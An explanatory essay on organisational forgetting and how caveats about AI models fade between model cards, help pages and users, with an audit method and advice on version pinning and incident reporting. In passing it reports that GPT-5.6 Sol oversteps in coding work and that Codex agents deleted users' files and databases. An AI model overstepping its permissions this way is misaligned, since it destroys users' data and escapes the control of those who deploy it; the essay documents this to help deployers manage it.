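The best-known estimates of organisational forgetting come from American shipyards in the Second World War, which built thousands of Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel. The yards took far fewer hours per ship as they gained experience. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) asked how much of that experience lasted. Studies of this kind use a simple model:

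*K*(*t*) = *λ* × *K*(*t* − 1) + *q*(*t*)

Here *K* is the yard's stock of useful experience, *q* is the experience it gains this month, and *λ* is the share of last month's stock that it keeps. If production stops, *q* is zero and the stock shrinks by the same proportion every month.

*The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay on the physicist César Hidalgo's 2025 book *The Infinite Alphabet*, quotes Hidalgo as saying that Argote, Beckman and Epple estimated that shipyards lost 15% to 25% of their experience a month, and that Peter Thompson later lowered the estimate to between 3% and 6%. A shipyard that loses 25% a month has 3% of its experience left after a year (0.75¹²), compared with 54% for one that loses 5% a month.

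| Source of the estimate | Kept each month | Left after a year | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, fastest loss | 75% | 3% | 2.4 months |
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, slowest loss | 85% | 14% | 4.3 months |
| Thompson, as Hidalgo reports him | about 95% | 54% | 13.5 months |

Even the last row may overstate the forgetting. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) rebuilt the data from records in the US National Archives so he could account for changes in the mix of ships each yard built. He concluded that the rates of forgetting were much smaller than earlier researchers had reported and "may well be zero". The passage from Hidalgo's book gives the number without that hedge, as often happens when people retell a finding.

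Studies of aircraft factories raise similar doubts. In *Is forgetting a problem?*, Clement (2011) describes work by three economists, two of whom had analysed production costs at McDonnell Douglas. Costs there and at Lockheed rose slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal, so large-scale forgetting was unlikely. Shortages of parts, strikes and requests to pull parts from unfinished planes explained much of what earlier researchers had put down to lost knowledge.

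Even if everyone agreed on how fast production skill fades, it would be an imperfect guide to how fast warnings fade. A shipyard's skill fades gradually, which shows up in the hours needed to build each ship, whereas an administrator either remembers to check an agent's permissions or doesn't. Warnings might fade faster, because welders practise every day the yard is open and nobody practises a warning about a rare event. Or they might last longer, because a firm can store a warning's exact words but not a welder's skill. The same arithmetic applies to both. A small difference in how much an organisation keeps each month becomes a large one within a year, and in this model a yard that loses 25% a month needs five times as much refreshing to stay level as one that loses 5%.

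### People, routines and software

Knowing where knowledge fades fastest is more useful for deciding where to put a caveat. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examined 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer. Each year, the suppliers lost more than 16% of the quality gains from everyday experience and 13% of the gains from deliberate projects. Knowledge built into technology faded less than knowledge held in routines or by staff. Gains from changing the production process faded, but gains from quality assurance projects didn't, possibly because regular checking reminds people what they are checking for.

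Organizations seem to lose more knowledge through staff turnover than through individual forgetting. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used records of ambulance runs for injured patients in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005 to follow both companies and individual paramedics. They found that the companies lost about twice as much knowledge to turnover as to the fading of individual skills. They also argue that failing to record experience can worsen both problems, because existing staff can't refresh their memories and new staff have nothing to consult. Ambulance companies have trouble keeping paramedics, so turnover would probably account for a smaller share of the loss in a firm where people stay for decades.

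A deployer can act on this without knowing its own rate. When the owner of an entry in the caveat register resigns, the deputy should go through each caveat with them before they leave and ask what would happen without its control. This does more to reduce the larger source of loss, staff departures, than an annual reminder to the remaining staff.

Building the caveat into software as a control protects it from staff turnover, but people lose track of why the control is there. A programmer can put the reason next to the control, in a comment such as "Stops the agent deleting files outside the project. Added after testing in September 2026. Ask the security lead before removing." An automatic test that fails when someone removes the control is even stronger, because it interrupts that person when they need the explanation.

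### Two models called GPT-5.6 Sol

A new version of a model can undo the work of keeping a caveat known, even if no staff leave. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT and kept the July version in Codex and ChatGPT Work. Each version has its own card, and OpenAI tells them apart by month.

| | July card | August card |
|---|---|---|
| Where the version ran from 6 August | Codex, ChatGPT Work | ChatGPT |
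| Factual errors | Slightly fewer than GPT-5.5 | Roughly 60% fewer than GPT-5.5 Instant |
| Score on clinicians' health questions (HealthBench Professional) | 60.5 | 54.0 |
| Overreach in coding work | Section 7.2, with the advice to supervise | Not covered |
| Overwriting users' data | Tested | Not covered |
| AI self-improvement | Assessed | Not tested again, because of similar capabilities |

Someone who searches for "GPT-5.6 Sol" and finds one card could easily apply it to the wrong product. A hospital that quoted 60.5 for ChatGPT in September would be quoting the other model's score, although the gap between the two scores may partly reflect different test settings. A software firm could promise its programmers 60% fewer factual errors based on a comparison that included neither the version in Codex nor its usual baseline.

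The August card has no section on alignment, which makes some sense for a version that OpenAI released for chat. The July advice on supervising Sol still applied to everyone using Codex, but a reader who assumes that the newest card replaces the older one would conclude that OpenAI no longer had any such advice. OpenAI states in the chapter on severe risks that the August models don't replace the earlier ones, but a programmer is unlikely to look there.

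Some results in the August card also come from models other than the one on sale. OpenAI ran the hacking tests on near-final versions and explained that it later added no training meant to improve hacking skills. Testing those versions is a reasonable way to save effort, but it gives readers another condition to remember along with the score.

A caveat can just as easily stay in use after the model it describes has changed. OpenAI tests its chat models in long simulated conversations about self-harm and measures the share of replies that comply with its policies. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.852 after its May update and 0.967 after its June update. If a school had written a strict warning based on the May score, it would have been outdated by July. The August version of Sol then scored 0.901, a statistically significant fall, although OpenAI saw no such increase in bad replies when it tried the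 model with real users. The school's warning would then have become more relevant again without being edited.

### Change logs, version pinning and expiry dates

The July card has a change log, and OpenAI dates some changes in the text, such as a correction to several charts on 27 June. A returning reader can find what is new without rereading 80 pages. But a change log only covers edits, so if a passage has stayed the same since June, the reader can't tell whether OpenAI checked it in August and still stands by it or hasn't looked at it since. A "last reviewed" date beside each important caveat would show which is true.

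Version pinning means requesting one dated version of a model from the developer's servers, so that an application stays on that version until its owner switches it. A deployer's local tests then stay relevant for longer. But developers eventually retire old versions, and a pinned application can miss safety improvements in newer ones. Pinning also fixes only the model, so the software around it can still change, as Codex's auto-review did in July. People who use a chatbot through its website usually can't pin anything.

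The firm should set an expiry date on the agent's permission to use other folders, so that the agent loses access until someone reviews the caveat and renews the permission. If the warning expires instead on 14 December and nobody is paying attention, the agent carries on without its controls. A calendar date isn't enough by itself, though. ChatGPT's everyday model changed in May, June and August, and a yearly review would have missed at least two of those changes.

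When a new version arrives, the deployer can copy every open caveat into the new version's entry and mark each one "not yet checked". It can then require evidence about the new version, such as a repeat of its own test, before closing a caveat. This creates some unnecessary work when the developer has fixed a fault, but starting each version with an empty list amounts to assuming that the developer has fixed every fault.

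### An audit that follows caveats to the user

A firm can find out how much information about caveats it has lost by checking what its users can see. The method below works for developers, integrators and deployers.

1. List the caveats in the source documents and draw a random sample before looking at any user pages. A deployer with 40 caveats can check them all. A developer with hundreds could start with 60, which gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.
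2. List every surface the user meets, such as the menu where they choose a model, the settings, the help pages, the release announcement and the training material. Save a dated copy of each.
3. Look for each caveat on each surface and score it as intact, weakened or absent. "Intact" should mean that the behaviour, the condition and the control are all there. Two people should score separately and report how often they disagreed.
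4. Take the best score for each caveat and compute the share that survived. Report the intact share and the weakened share separately, because a single average hides the difference.

The caveat about Sol scores badly by this method. The table lists it as a single statement, that Sol oversteps more than GPT-5.5 and that users should supervise Sol on long coding tasks.

| Surface in July 2026 | Score | Reason |
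|---|---|---|
| Opening summary of the July card | Weakened | Has the behaviour but not the advice |
| Codex pages on permissions | Absent | Same warning about full access for every model |
| GitHub's model comparison page | Absent | Recommends Sol for long tasks, with a link to the card |
| GitHub's card for the Copilot agents | Weakened | Asks for human oversight of agents in general |

Brittney Ball published a small audit of this type in her documentation newsletter, *This Week In AI Docs*, the day after Anthropic filed an amended prospectus for its share sale (Ball, 2026). She picked six risks that the company had disclosed to investors and looked for them on the pages that Claude's users, parents and business customers reach. She devised the scoring herself, giving a disclosure 2 points if the user's page had the same specific fact, 1 if users got a weaker version or would have to find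 it in a research post, and 0 if it appeared only in the prospectus.

Of the six disclosures, one was intact, four were weakened and one was absent, for a score of 6 out of 12. The intact one was that Claude can give false answers, which most AI companies already admit. On age limits, the help page describes systems for detecting users under 18, while Anthropic tells investors in the prospectus that minors have got through. Part of the loss is explained by dates, since the two help pages Ball checked were from March and May and could not have mentioned Anthropic's September research post about four cybersecurity incidents.

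The result depends on her rules. She says that counting a research post as only 1 point lowered Anthropic's score on two of the six rows. If both had earned full marks, the total would have been 8 out of 12 and three disclosures would have counted as intact. Under her 1-point rule, the link on GitHub's comparison page might have earned 1 point in the table above. She also chose the six risks because they would affect users' decisions. That is a sensible way to find important gaps, but it can't give a survival rate for the whole prospectus. Lawyers write a prospectus partly to protect the company from shareholders, so a lot of it doesn't belong on a help page.

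A firm can measure how quickly it loses caveats by repeating the audit. If 36 of a deployer's caveats are intact at launch and 27 of those are still intact a year later, the firm has kept 75% over the year, or about 97.6% a month. It can compare departments or products in the same way. It should first exclude from the count any caveats it retired on purpose. It should also ask a few users "What would you check before giving the agent access to a live database?" rather than "Have you read the guidance?", because a caveat can stay on a help page for years after anyone last read it.

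### Reporting back to the developer

Developers can't revise a caveat without learning what happened after release. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya found that model developers offer email addresses, forms and community forums for feedback. But they found little public information on what developers do with the feedback, few summaries of what users had reported, and few incentives to report anything, apart from rewards for finding certain flaws. Outside databases collect reports of AI incidents, but with little coordination between them.

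Privacy rules or competition may also stop a company that builds an application from sharing its records with the developer. Pratt and Tanjaya add that, without agreed standards, there is often "finger-pointing" over who should document what. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) write in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that makers of physical goods can often identify, isolate and replace a bad component, but AI supply chains lack the practices that make this possible.

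A deployer can make its report easier to use by including:

- the model and its release month, since "GPT-5.6 Sol" alone is ambiguous
- the prompt, reasoning setting, tools and permissions
- what the user asked for and what the agent did, with the log
- how many tasks the deployer had run in the same configuration
- the published caveat that the incident supports or contradicts, if there is one

Deployers can easily forget to report the number of tasks. A developer that receives five reports of deleted files learns that a fault exists, but it needs a figure such as "8 incidents in 2,000 tasks" to compare the rate outside the company with the one in its card. A deployer that uses Codex also has to turn on log export before anything goes wrong. It should send the report to both the developer and the integrator, because the integrator may not forward it.

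OpenAI repaired Codex in response to users' reports of deletions in July but did not revise section 7.2 of the card. The engineers who fixed the product had learned which settings were most common among the affected users, but an administrator reading the card in September still couldn't find that information there.

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues separate four responses to harm: stopping it, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it next time. A revised caveat is a form of prevention and does nothing for Bruno Lemos's database. It helps the next deployer only if that deployer hears about it, and people who read a card at launch rarely go back to check for edits. A developer that knows which customers run a model can send them the revised paragraph with the old wording beside it.
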